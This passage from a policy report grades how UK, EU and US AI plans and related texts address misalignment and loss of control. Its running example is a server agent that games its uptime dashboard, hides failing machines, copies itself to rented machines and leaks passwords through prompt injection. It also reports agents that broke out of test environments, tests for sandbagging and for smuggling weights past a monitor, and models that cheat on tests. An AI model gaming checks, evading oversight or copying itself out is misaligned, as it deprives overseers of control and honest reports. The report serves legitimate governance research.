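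Recommendation 23 is also firmer than the American research item, because the institute already existed and had loss of control in its remit. But loss of control was one of four priorities, alongside misuse, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards against attack. A minister could meet the wording of the recommendation by expanding work on the other three and letting the work on loss of control lapse.

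Clifford adds that the government must quickly make clear how it will regulate frontier models. He calls preserving the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI has built up "a top priority", and sets no other aim for the regulation. This aim is sensible if AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, but he doesn't say what the regulation would protect people from.

Recommendation 29 concerns assurance, meaning the tests and checks that let a buyer trust a product. Clifford wants more money for new assurance tools and for AISI's safety research grants. He also wants government-backed tools to assess whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended".

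Those last three words come close to the definition of misalignment. Whether such a tool would catch a misaligned system depends on how the tester determines what was intended. The server agent would have passed if the tester had compared its results with the written target, but failed if the tester had asked the company what it really wanted and then checked the machines. Clifford's stated purpose is "to increase trust and adoption", which a simple product test could serve. The recommendation therefore counts as "served by a measure" for misalignment, but only weakly. For loss of control it is "absent", because Clifford does not ask for any test of whether people can stop a system.

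Recommendation 28 could make matters worse. Clifford suggests that if regulators remain too cautious, the government should consider a central body with "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products and override a sector's rules. The body would take on liability for the risks and could begin with small pilots. Sector rules may require that a person be able to intervene, and Clifford does not exempt such requirements from being overridden, so a regulator that insisted on an off-switch could be overruled. Just Security quotes a lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons who warned that a regulator that put people's rights before innovation might be "sidelined and overridden".

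### Safety as a national strength

A count of six words in the plan, from the foreword to the conclusion, gives the following result.

| Word | Uses | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 14 | AISI, by name or as a kind of institute (4); research, researchers and grants (4); Britain's leadership (2); the phrase "regulation, safety and assurance" (2); who will shape future AI (2) |
| "Risk" and its forms | 9 | Falling behind, or investing too little or too much (3); willingness to take risks (3); AI infrastructure (1); liability for products on trial (1); AI itself (1) |
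| "Control" and its forms | 2 | Copyright holders' control of their work; bureaucratic controls on purchases |
| "Alignment" | 0 | |
| "Oversight" | 0 | |
| "AGI" | 0 | |

The American plan, in contrast, uses the word "safety" only once. In the UK plan, Clifford lists "global leadership on AI safety and governance" among four national strengths, along with research, start-ups and the big AI companies' London offices, and says that without these strengths his ambitions "would not be credible". In the foreword, Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, similarly writes that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety". His wording presents safety as something Britain has already done well and opportunity as the next task.

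*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". This is right about the emphasis, though Clifford still uses the word "safety" fourteen times. He uses it mostly for an institution, a field of research or a national reputation, and none of these uses comes with an example of something unsafe. Of his nine uses of "risk", only the one about "the most significant risks" plainly refers to what AI itself might do to people, and in three others he recommends taking more risk.

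### The government's reply

Clifford was an outside adviser, so ministers could have added what he left out. In January 2025, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) addressed all fifty of his recommendations. Ministers agreed with 47, partly agreed with two, and responded to the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation.

The reply to Recommendation 23 goes further than the recommendation. Kyle's department promises to confirm AISI's funding and consult on legislation, and says the government intends to make the institute a statutory body. The legislation would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect citizens and assets from "critical risks associated with the next generation of the most powerful AI models".

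This is the strongest sentence about danger in either document. Clifford wrote of risks from AI in general, whereas the department ties them to a particular class of future models and calls them critical. It doesn't specify the risks, which could include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though the mention of "assets" slightly suggests security. The response neither names nor describes misalignment or loss of control, but it counts as "served by a measure" for both because of the support for AISI. The promised law might have done more, for instance by obliging companies to let the institute test their models, but the department doesn't say what the law would require.

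The rest of the response adds little on either risk. Starmer's foreword praises the country's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety". In reply to Recommendation 29, the department says it will look for ways to grow "the domestic AI safety market", which makes safety a product that British firms can sell. The response does not address Clifford's prediction about agentic systems, perhaps because it was not a recommendation. The reply to Recommendation 28 also does not mention the body with higher risk tolerance, and promises only that departments will ask the relevant regulators to report on how they promote innovation.

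The department said it would deliver its answer on AISI and the legislation in spring 2025. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They added that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to new models before their release.

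### One Year On

In January 2026 the UK government reported in a progress update, *One Year On*, that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had received £240 million for "frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience", a phrase close to the wording of Recommendation 23. The institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

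Two phrases in the update come close to the subject. One is "the international Alignment Project", which ministers mention in a list of the institute's achievements. The word "alignment" appears nowhere else in the plan, the response or the update. There is a case for grading misalignment "named" on this basis, but "served by a measure" is fairer, because ministers do not explain the project's title and a reader new to the field could easily take it for an effort to bring countries' rules into line.

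The other phrase concerns an international network of testing bodies that AISI chairs. Ministers write that this increases Britain's influence on "how advanced systems are evaluated and controlled". The phrase does apply the idea of control to AI systems, but "controlled" may only mean regulated, and the sentence is about Britain's influence. Ministers do not suggest that control could fail. The grade for loss of control is also "served by a measure", because of the funding for AISI.

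Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, writes in the update's foreword that Britain will succeed only if people have "the confidence this technology is safe" and get support through the changes it brings. Her examples are a new unit to study AI's effect on jobs and a programme to train ten million workers. Clifford had predicted agentic systems "very soon" a year earlier, but neither Kendall nor her colleagues mention them.

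By the autumn of 2026, ministers were writing quite differently. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) referred to "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". A plan containing that clause would have been rated both "named" and "described". Later that month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI.

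On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister, called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out guardrails, the first of which is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes the opposite of misalignment and loss of control in non-technical language. The statement also promises better healthcare, jobs and growth. Burnham, however, had evidence that Clifford lacked, because by then AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

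## What the EU plan says about general intelligence and trustworthy AI

Of the three plans, only the European Commission's uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The Commission expects the next generation of AI models to move towards it and gives this as a reason to build very large computing centres, but it doesn't discuss what such models might do wrong. When it writes about safety, it mostly means compliance with European law.

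### General intelligence as a reason to build

In the plan's section on AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, the Commission says that in two years models have gone from processing text to "reasoning, multimodal capabilities and agentic behaviour" (multimodal models also handle images or sound). The Commission expects a further leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" that can tackle highly complex and varied tasks, "matching human capabilities".

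The EU's best AI supercomputers have up to 25,000 processors, and in the plan's next paragraph the Commission argues that leading the next wave of models will take far more. It therefore wants to raise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for AI infrastructure including up to five gigafactories.

This makes sense if more capable models need more computing power. But a system that matched people at most tasks would presumably match them at planning ahead and getting round supervision, which Bengio and colleagues count among the capabilities necessary for loss of control. In effect, the Commission forecasts those capabilities without asking whether a system might use them against its operators. The passage is rated "absent" for both misalignment and loss of control, as is Clifford's forecast about agentic systems in the UK plan.

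The Commission wants the gigafactories to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which included a clause on models evading human control, covered models about ten thousand times smaller. Parameter counts are a crude guide to what a model can do, but the Commission had at least as much reason as the Biden administration to mention this risk.

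Under the EU plan, the gigafactories have to take account of power supply, energy and water efficiency, and recycling. The Commission also lists what it will discuss with consortia that want to build one: the partnership, budget, location, computing performance, technical specifications, sustainability and feasibility. The list does not include how the consortia would test or contain the models.

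The plan mentions AGI for the second and last time when it discusses funding. It says Europe needs bigger companies to advance the frontier, "including towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the Commission suggests investment funds that could help them grow. The Commission's published questions and answers about the plan do not mention AGI.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), in *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), read the forecast as evidence that Brussels believes Europe could be the first to build AGI, or at least be among the front-runners. The institute said that creating AGI "raises ethical questions", but did not specify them and went on to discuss the gigafactories' use of water and electricity.

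Kris Shrishak (2025), a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, attacked the Commission's "wholesale acceptance" of the forecast in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*. Shrishak regards AGI as hype spread by AI companies and by people who think AI threatens human existence. If the term came from these groups, the Commission adopted it without the fear that some of them attach to it.

In *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Juijn and Janků welcomed the gigafactories and asked for one to be secure enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing or sabotaging models. Some of the same security measures might also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to outside machines, but Juijn and Janků do not mention this.

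Both also contributed to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a longer report with RAND Europe (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). It quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, telling a budget conference that officials once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said. The plan's forecast was therefore consistent with its most senior sponsor's public statements. Negele and colleagues discuss the possibility that AGI could shift power to AI systems themselves. They also found that the EU's strategies, including this plan, do not integrate economic policy, safety, defence and international governance in the way AGI would require.

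### Two meanings of "aligned"

The Commission lists Europe's strengths on the first page of the plan, including a large single market with a single set of safety rules. These rules include the AI Act, "ensuring AI is trustworthy and aligned with EU values". The values it mentions on that page are democracy, cultural diversity and fundamental rights.

"Aligned" here means that an AI system meets public standards, and legislators bring this about by passing rules. In the technical sense, an aligned system pursues what its developers or users intended, and alignment happens mainly in training and testing.

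A system can pass either comparison and fail the other. If a government orders a system that scores citizens on their social behaviour and penalises those with low scores, the system may do exactly what its developers intended and still conflict with EU values, which is why the AI Act bans certain practices of this kind. By contrast, the server agent that gamed its dashboard was misaligned but violated nobody's fundamental rights.

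The two meanings overlap. A developer may want a recruitment system to treat applicants equally, but training may teach it something else. A regulator who tests for discrimination would then discover a misaligned system. Enforcing European law can therefore expose some misalignment, when the unintended goal leads to a harm that the law already forbids. The Commission doesn't make this connection, and its sentence is too general to count as a measure, so the grade is "absent" for both risks.

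The Commission uses "trustworthy" five times in the plan, four times about AI and once about data sharing, but never defines it. It comes closest when it says that the AI Act ensures AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and is of the highest quality", and calls this "a selling point for European providers".

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The Commission simplifies when it describes the Act as imposing requirements "only on high-risk AI applications". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists four categories in the Act: unacceptable-risk systems, which the Act bans; high-risk systems; limited-risk systems, whose makers must meet transparency requirements; and minimal-risk systems, which carry no obligations. A high-risk system is a regulated product, a safety component of one, or a type of system on a separate list that the Commission can update.

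A system's risk category depends mainly on what it is for. An agent that keeps an ordinary company's website online would probably not be classed as high-risk, however badly its training had gone.

The simplification also leaves out the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which matter most for anything approaching AGI. A footnote two pages later gives the date they take effect, 2 August 2025, but someone who read only the main text could conclude that the Act requires nothing of the models the gigafactories would train.

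The plan mentions the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI once. The Code shows companies how to follow those rules. The Commission writes that it "facilitates compliance by steering co-regulatory instruments", and gives technical standards and the Code as examples. It does not say which risks the Code covers.

The Code was still a draft in April 2025. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies that sign the final version's safety and security chapter must identify, assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission's support for the Code therefore earns the grade "served by a measure" for loss of control, by the same reasoning as Clifford's support for AISI. Misalignment gets the same grade because a developer can hardly judge whether a model might escape control without checking it for unintended goals.

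The credit belongs more to the Act than to the plan, because the Act's rules would have applied even if the Commission had never written the plan. The plan mainly adds a help desk, guidance, templates and training for companies that have to comply.

The Commission also wants to "first gain experience" with the Act before considering any new AI legislation, and asks companies where the existing rules could be simpler. This is reasonable for a law that was only partly in force, but if the next generation of models did bring the leap towards AGI, the EU would probably have to rely on rules that legislators had agreed before the Commission made its forecast.

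### Counting the words

The count below covers the plan's full text, including footnotes and final pages but excluding web addresses. It also covers the European Commission's *Annex to the AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which describes 13 public computing centres called AI factories.

| Word | Plan | Annex | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | 2 | 0 | The case for gigafactories; investment in AI companies |
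| "Control" and its forms | 4 | 0 | Textile machinery (2); a biogas plant (1); data centres run from outside Europe (1) |
| "Aligned" and related forms | 3 | 0 | AI and EU values; data policies; coordination of education projects |
| "Safe" and "safety" | 5 | 1 | AI in general (3, and 1 in the annex); the EU's safety rules (1); robotic ships (1) |
| "Risk" and its forms | 7 | 0 | The AI Act's "high-risk" category (4) and "risk-based" approach (1); economic security (1); making investment less risky (1) |
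| "Oversight" | 0 | 0 | |

The textile and biogas examples come from small firms that used AI to control machinery or product quality. Three of the four uses of "control" are therefore about what AI can control, and none is about people controlling AI. Five of the seven uses of "risk" repeat the Act's labels, and the Commission never gives an example of a risk that an advanced model might pose.

In the plan's final pages, the Commission also says it wants to lead international efforts on AI by, among other things, "ensuring trust through guardrails". It does not say what the guardrails would prevent, so the grade is "absent" for both misalignment and loss of control.

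The annex uses "safe" once, in a promise that Luxembourg's AI factory will help companies develop "trustworthy, and safe AI solutions". In the entry for Poland, the centre offers developers datasets "supporting explainable AI frameworks". Explainable AI means methods that give reasons for a system's output, and it overlaps with interpretability. The Polish centre is offering data and does not propose any research into how models work, so this report grades the entry "absent" for both misalignment and loss of control. A more generous reader might count it as a measure against misalignment.

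### The Apply AI Strategy

Six months later, on 8 October, the European Commission published its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a follow-up on getting companies and public bodies to use AI. The strategy repeats the forecast in stronger terms. The Commission now believes that progress on models' memory, reasoning and autonomy is "paving the way" to AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can.

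It also defines AI agents as systems that can "independently make decisions and take actions" and that act autonomously "to achieve predefined objectives". The word "predefined" implies that an agent pursues the objective somebody defined for it, but the agent in the coin experiment learned a different objective from the one the researchers had defined.

Unlike the April plan, the strategy connects safety with frontier models and agents. In a passage on space systems, the Commission promises to support both, "ensuring safety is embedded by design". Later it writes that they need support "with safety and security as integral features". These phrases describe the intended result but not how anyone would achieve it, which is too little to count as "served by a measure".

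The research programme is more concrete. The Commission had already announced RAISE, a body to pool money, data and computing power for AI research. In October it added that RAISE will fund basic research on AI capabilities, "in particular safe and secure frontier AI". This counts as "served by a measure" for both misalignment and loss of control, but only weakly, because "safe" could mean little more than dependable and the research's stated aim is to advance capabilities.

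The plan comes closest to discussing frontier risk in a passage on international cooperation. The Commission calls investment in frontier AI important for Europe's preparedness, then mentions supervision by its AI Office under the AI Act "to mitigate safety challenges". It refers separately to "dangers posed by malicious users". The "safety challenges" could therefore include dangers that don't involve an adversary, as could the unforeseen risks in the American sentence, but the Commission also names an office with legal powers to deal with them. Both risks are graded "served by a measure" because the "safety challenges" are too vague for "described".

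The strategy says the Code of Practice brings "clarity regarding the applicable rules". The Commission links the code to only one specific concern, copyright, which it discusses in a footnote.

The word "oversight" does not appear in the strategy, even in the part on defence. There, the Commission wants to speed up AI-enabled command and control and the use of "autonomous features" in border security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Apply AI Strategy* (2025), which list the planned actions with target dates, also include no action on human oversight or loss of control. The entry for frontier AI covers competitions to build open models and faster progress in capabilities. The word "safety" appears once in the list of actions, in reference to medical devices. Another entry would fund models that let robots "plan and act with autonomy while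 respecting physical constraints", but it does not mention constraints set by people.

The strategy mentions losing control once, in its section on farming, where the Commission writes that farmers hesitate to adopt AI partly out of "fear to lose control over decision-making". A farmer who dislikes a program's advice can presumably still ignore it or switch the program off. This is quite different from the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, so the grade is "absent". The Commission treats the fear as an obstacle to adoption and proposes an online platform to help farmers find AI tools and to "increase trust among farmers in AI-enabled applications", but it proposes no check on whether the fear is justified.

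## Where the same governments named loss of control elsewhere in 2025

In the months after their plans appeared, European and British bodies published texts that explicitly name loss of control. The clearest US wording of 2025 is in a bill by two senators. The US executive branch came closest in a memo on how agencies use AI and in a technical note about models that cheat on tests.

### The EU's Code of Practice

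On 10 July 2025, three months after its plan, the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts it had appointed. The plan had mentioned the code only as a help with compliance. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists "misalignment with human intent or values", deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources of this risk. Both misalignment and loss of control therefore get the grade "named".

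The definition covers mild cases, since it does not require that regaining control be impossible or very costly. But the chapter deals only with systemic risks, which the AI Act defines as risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. A server agent that games one company's dashboard would fall far short of that definition. The chapter therefore covers misalignment only as a possible source of much larger harm.

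Loss of control is one of four risks the chapter singles out. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A company has to assess these four for every model the chapter covers. For most other risks, it can examine its model and conclude that the risk is not systemic.

Samwald and colleagues also list the sources of systemic risk, sorted into capabilities, propensities and circumstances. These categories are much like the international report's three conditions for loss of control. The capabilities include a model's ability to evade human oversight and to recognise when it is being tested. The propensities include misalignment with human intent and, as a separate entry, "lack of performance reliability", two problems that policy documents often merge.

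### What a signatory has to do

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risks and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most advanced models. For loss of control, the framework must contain measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The company outlines the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

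Before releasing a model, the company works out scenarios in which people might lose control of it, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and some must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging).

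The company normally has to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well, unless it searched early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are flawed or a person or the model gets around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before going further.

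Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards but do not prescribe a set. The examples include removing training data that might teach a model to misreport its reasoning, and defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards. They are firmer on security. They define "insider threats" to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and they expect companies to isolate models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) so that a model cannot easily copy itself out. The server agent that started a copy of itself on rented machines would be an insider threat under this definition, even though no human attacker was involved.

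Around the time of release, the company has to send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to proceed, supplies its test results with random samples, and specifies how the company intends the model to behave. This specification helps with a problem in Clifford's proposal for tools to check that AI systems "work as intended", because testers can compare the model's behaviour with a written intention. That intention can still be a poor one, as the uptime figure was.

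The report should also help the AI Office notice changes in the wider risk. The chapter gives the example of a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. This kind of change worried the IAPS researchers when they read the American plan.

The company has to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

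The weak point is that each company sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. A developer that considered loss of control far-fetched could set tiers that reflect that view, though it would have to defend them to the AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed by July 2026. Most of the signatories do not build models advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to matter to them. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their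 statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

Outside experts wrote the chapter, so its wording is not strictly the Commission's own, just as Clifford's was not the British government's. But the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. In its press release announcing the Code, quoted by ASIS International, the Commission itself mentioned "risks related to loss of control over the model" alongside chemical and biological weapons.

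### Recital 110 of the AI Act

Legislators had written about the risk before the Commission drafted its plan. Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of 180 opening paragraphs that explain the law's reasons, describes what systemic risks might include. It refers to potential misuse "or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and later to models that make copies of themselves or train other models (European Commission, *Recital 110*).

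The recital uses "alignment" in its technical sense, unlike "aligned" in the Commission's plan, so it names misalignment. For loss of control, "describes" is fairer than "names", because "issues of control" is vague on its own and becomes clear only when read with the words about human intent and self-replication.

The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches", so the legislators were reporting others' concerns as well as adopting them. Recitals impose no obligations of their own, as the online guide *Recitals* explains, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The binding rule is Article 55, which requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that ignored loss of control entirely would therefore have to argue against both the recital and the Code.

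### What the Commission can enforce in late 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission writes in an online answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that it can now request information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

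These powers concern the Act, not the Code, so a company that never signed the Code is still liable if it fails to manage systemic risks, and one that signed cannot treat its signature as conclusive proof that it complied. The Commission also has an option between talks and a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how a company can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, which the Commission can make legally binding.

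Enforcement starts later, in August 2027, for models that were already on the market, according to the Commission's announcement of the Code, as reprinted in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked the makers of the most advanced models extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations.

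The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could open that month or in January. But legal experts doubt that the Act covers the two breakouts, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Until the Commission or a court settles this, it is unclear whether the EU's rules on loss of control apply in the laboratory, where developers may first lose control of a new model.

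Staffing is another limit. The chairs of the safety and security chapter urged the Commission in July 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A year later the AI Office's safety team had 38, a Commission official told Soares.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British texts come from AISI, which the government had renamed in February 2025. By April the institute had published a blog post that mentioned "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" and advertised for researchers to work on it. According to techUK (2025), the institute published a full research agenda on 6 May, less than four months after Clifford's plan.

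The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, crime and dangerous science. Two concern AI's effects on society and its influence on individuals. The institute deals with misalignment and loss of control in the remaining area, "Autonomous Systems".

Its staff write that future models may increasingly be able to cause catastrophic harm on their own. They want to find out whether today's models have enough "control mechanisms and alignment for the capabilities they possess". They study whether models can get round the measures meant to restrain them, and whether models are inclined to do so, for example by "attempting to permanently circumvent human control". Both risks are graded "named".

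The team measures a broad ability that could lead to loss of control by breaking it down into smaller skills. It builds tests for those skills, often with simulated websites and networks, and runs them on models before and after release. A set of 50 tasks covers the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while completing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it.

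When it published the agenda, the institute had tests for capabilities but was still planning most of its work on propensities. It expected to test models for self-preservation and for subverting controls. It also planned three kinds of sandbagging tests: for models that misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch, for models that wait to misbehave until a date after testing should have ended, and for models that underperform because they recognise a test. The American plan's item on evaluations would let a system pass on good measured performance alone, and these tests address that problem.

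The AI Security Institute's alignment team was blunter in a companion post, writing that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". Clifford never used the term AGI, nor did ministers in their reply to him, but this team inside the same government was treating AGI as a planning assumption.

Still, the agenda opens much like the plan. Its introduction describes AI as central to economic growth and better public services, and gives public trust and safe adoption as reasons to deal with the risks. The institute nevertheless names loss of control a few pages later.

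The Alignment Project funds similar research outside the institute. On 1 August, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) described it as a global fund of over £15 million for "AI control and alignment research", backed by governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists. Ministers mentioned this "international Alignment Project" without explanation in their January 2026 update.

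In one of its more technical proposals, the AI Security Institute asks for sets of problems that realistically represent the alignment problems that might arise once AI systems do AI research. It wants problems on which more capable models do no better than weaker ones, or do worse, because these would show where progress in AI does not by itself bring progress in alignment.

The agenda commits the AI Security Institute only to its own research, and the institute's staff call it "a snapshot in time". The institute has continued to study loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter headed "Loss of control risks" and tracks how well successive models do on simplified self-replication and AI research tasks.

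### The American executive

The Trump administration does not appear to have published anything in 2025 that names loss of control as a risk from AI systems, though three of its texts discuss closely related subjects.

The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April. It requires human oversight when an agency uses AI in ways that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and a fail-safe where practicable. A fail-safe would help against an AI agent that misbehaved without being attacked, so the memo counts as "served by a measure" for loss of control. Unlike the White House plan, the memo is binding on agencies. But it excludes national security systems, and so probably many of the military workflows that the plan proposes to hand over to AI permanently.

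CAISI's best-known publication of the year was its 30 September evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. This is prompt injection, the same trick that made the server agent send out passwords. It is a security problem rather than misalignment or loss of control, so the evaluation's grade is "absent" for both risks.

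In December CAISI published a short research note on cheating in tests of AI agents. The staff described models that passed a test by exploiting the gap between what it was meant to measure and how the testers had built it, for example by looking up the solution to a hacking exercise online. The server agent did much the same with its dashboard. The note is mainly about keeping test results valid, but it plainly describes a mild form of misalignment, so "described" seems the right rating for misalignment. The rating for loss of control is "absent".

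In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, and the problems it listed included models that pursue misaligned objectives even when no attacker is involved. The American executive branch therefore started using the vocabulary of misalignment, though in a request for comments and after 2025 had ended.

### The American Congress

Congress went further than the executive, but only one of its relevant texts from 2025 became law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI. It must also draw up policy on adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and on reducing their risks.

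The White House plan never mentions AGI, but Congress put the subject into law five months later. The committee's task is broad enough to include systems that escape control, but the committee could also spend its time on adoption and on what rivals are building. Both risks are therefore rated "served by a measure", but only weakly. The act requires the department to hold the discussion but does not specify an outcome.

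The strongest American text of the year is a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September. It would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to a testing programme at the Energy Department before deployment, with heavy daily fines for those that refused. The programme's subjects would include the "loss-of-control scenario".

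The senators define loss of control very broadly. Their definition covers a system that subverts oversight or shutdown, but also one that only breaks its operators' rules or pursues goals they did not intend. The server agent that hid failing machines from its dashboard would qualify, even though an engineer easily corrected it. The bill names loss of control and describes misalignment as a case of it. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025, and the federal bills that members introduced in 2026 had not become law by early December of that year.

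The table gives the grade for each text. All date from 2025 except the recital, which is part of the 2024 Act.

| Government | Document | Misalignment | Loss of control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, recital 110 | Named | Described | No, but it guides the reading of binding articles |
| EU | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Named | Named | Voluntary; one way to comply with a binding law |
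| UK | AISI's research agenda | Named | Named | No |
| UK | AISI's Alignment Project | Named | Served by a measure | No; a research fund |
| US, executive | Memorandum M-25-21 | Absent | Served by a measure | Yes, on federal agencies |
| US, executive | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | Absent | Absent | No |
| US, executive | CAISI's note on cheating in tests | Described | Absent | No |
| US, Congress (enacted) | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Served by a measure | Served by a measure | Yes, on the Defense Department |
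| US, Congress (proposed) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Described | Named | No; not passed |

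## What can be inferred from an omission

None of the three plans names misalignment or loss of control, although officials or legislators in all three places wrote about at least one of them elsewhere. Someone who concludes from this that the drafters did not believe in the risk is making what historians call an argument from silence. Philosophers have worked out when such arguments succeed.

### The argument and its premises

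*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) illustrates inference from an omission with a Sherlock Holmes story. Somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night, the dog does not bark, and Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works because a dog would nearly always bark at a stranger.

Applied to the plans, the argument has three premises: the drafters knew about the risk, they would have had reason to mention it in this kind of document if they had believed in it, and they did not mention it. The conclusion is that they probably did not believe in it.

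The philosopher Timothy McGrew treats arguments from silence as a matter of probability. As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, McGrew asks how likely it is that, if an event had happened, an author would have noticed it, the author would have recorded it, and the record would have survived. The product of these three probabilities, *p*, is approximately the chance of finding a record of a real event. If the event was initially as likely as not to have happened, and a search finds no record, the probability that it did not happen is 1 / (2 − *p*).

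With a probability of 0.9 for each of the three steps, *p* is about 0.73 and the silence raises the probability from 50 to 79 percent. With 0.67 for each step, *p* falls to 0.30 and the result stays below 60 percent, so the argument has very little force even though each step is more likely than not to hold.

The question for the plans is whether their drafters believed in the risk of misalignment and loss of control. The governments published the full texts, so missing passages can't explain an omission. It also matters whether the drafters knew of the risk, because silence from people who had never heard of it would show ignorance rather than disbelief.

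The drafters had very probably heard of loss of control. Clifford recommended more money for an institute whose remit included it, and an earlier UK Government paper of scenarios for 2030 had discussed AGI and what agents would need to work without human oversight. The Commission wrote its plan while its appointed experts were drafting the Code of Practice. The White House counted rescinding Biden's order as progress, so somebody there had presumably read at least part of the order, though they may not have read its clause on evading human control.

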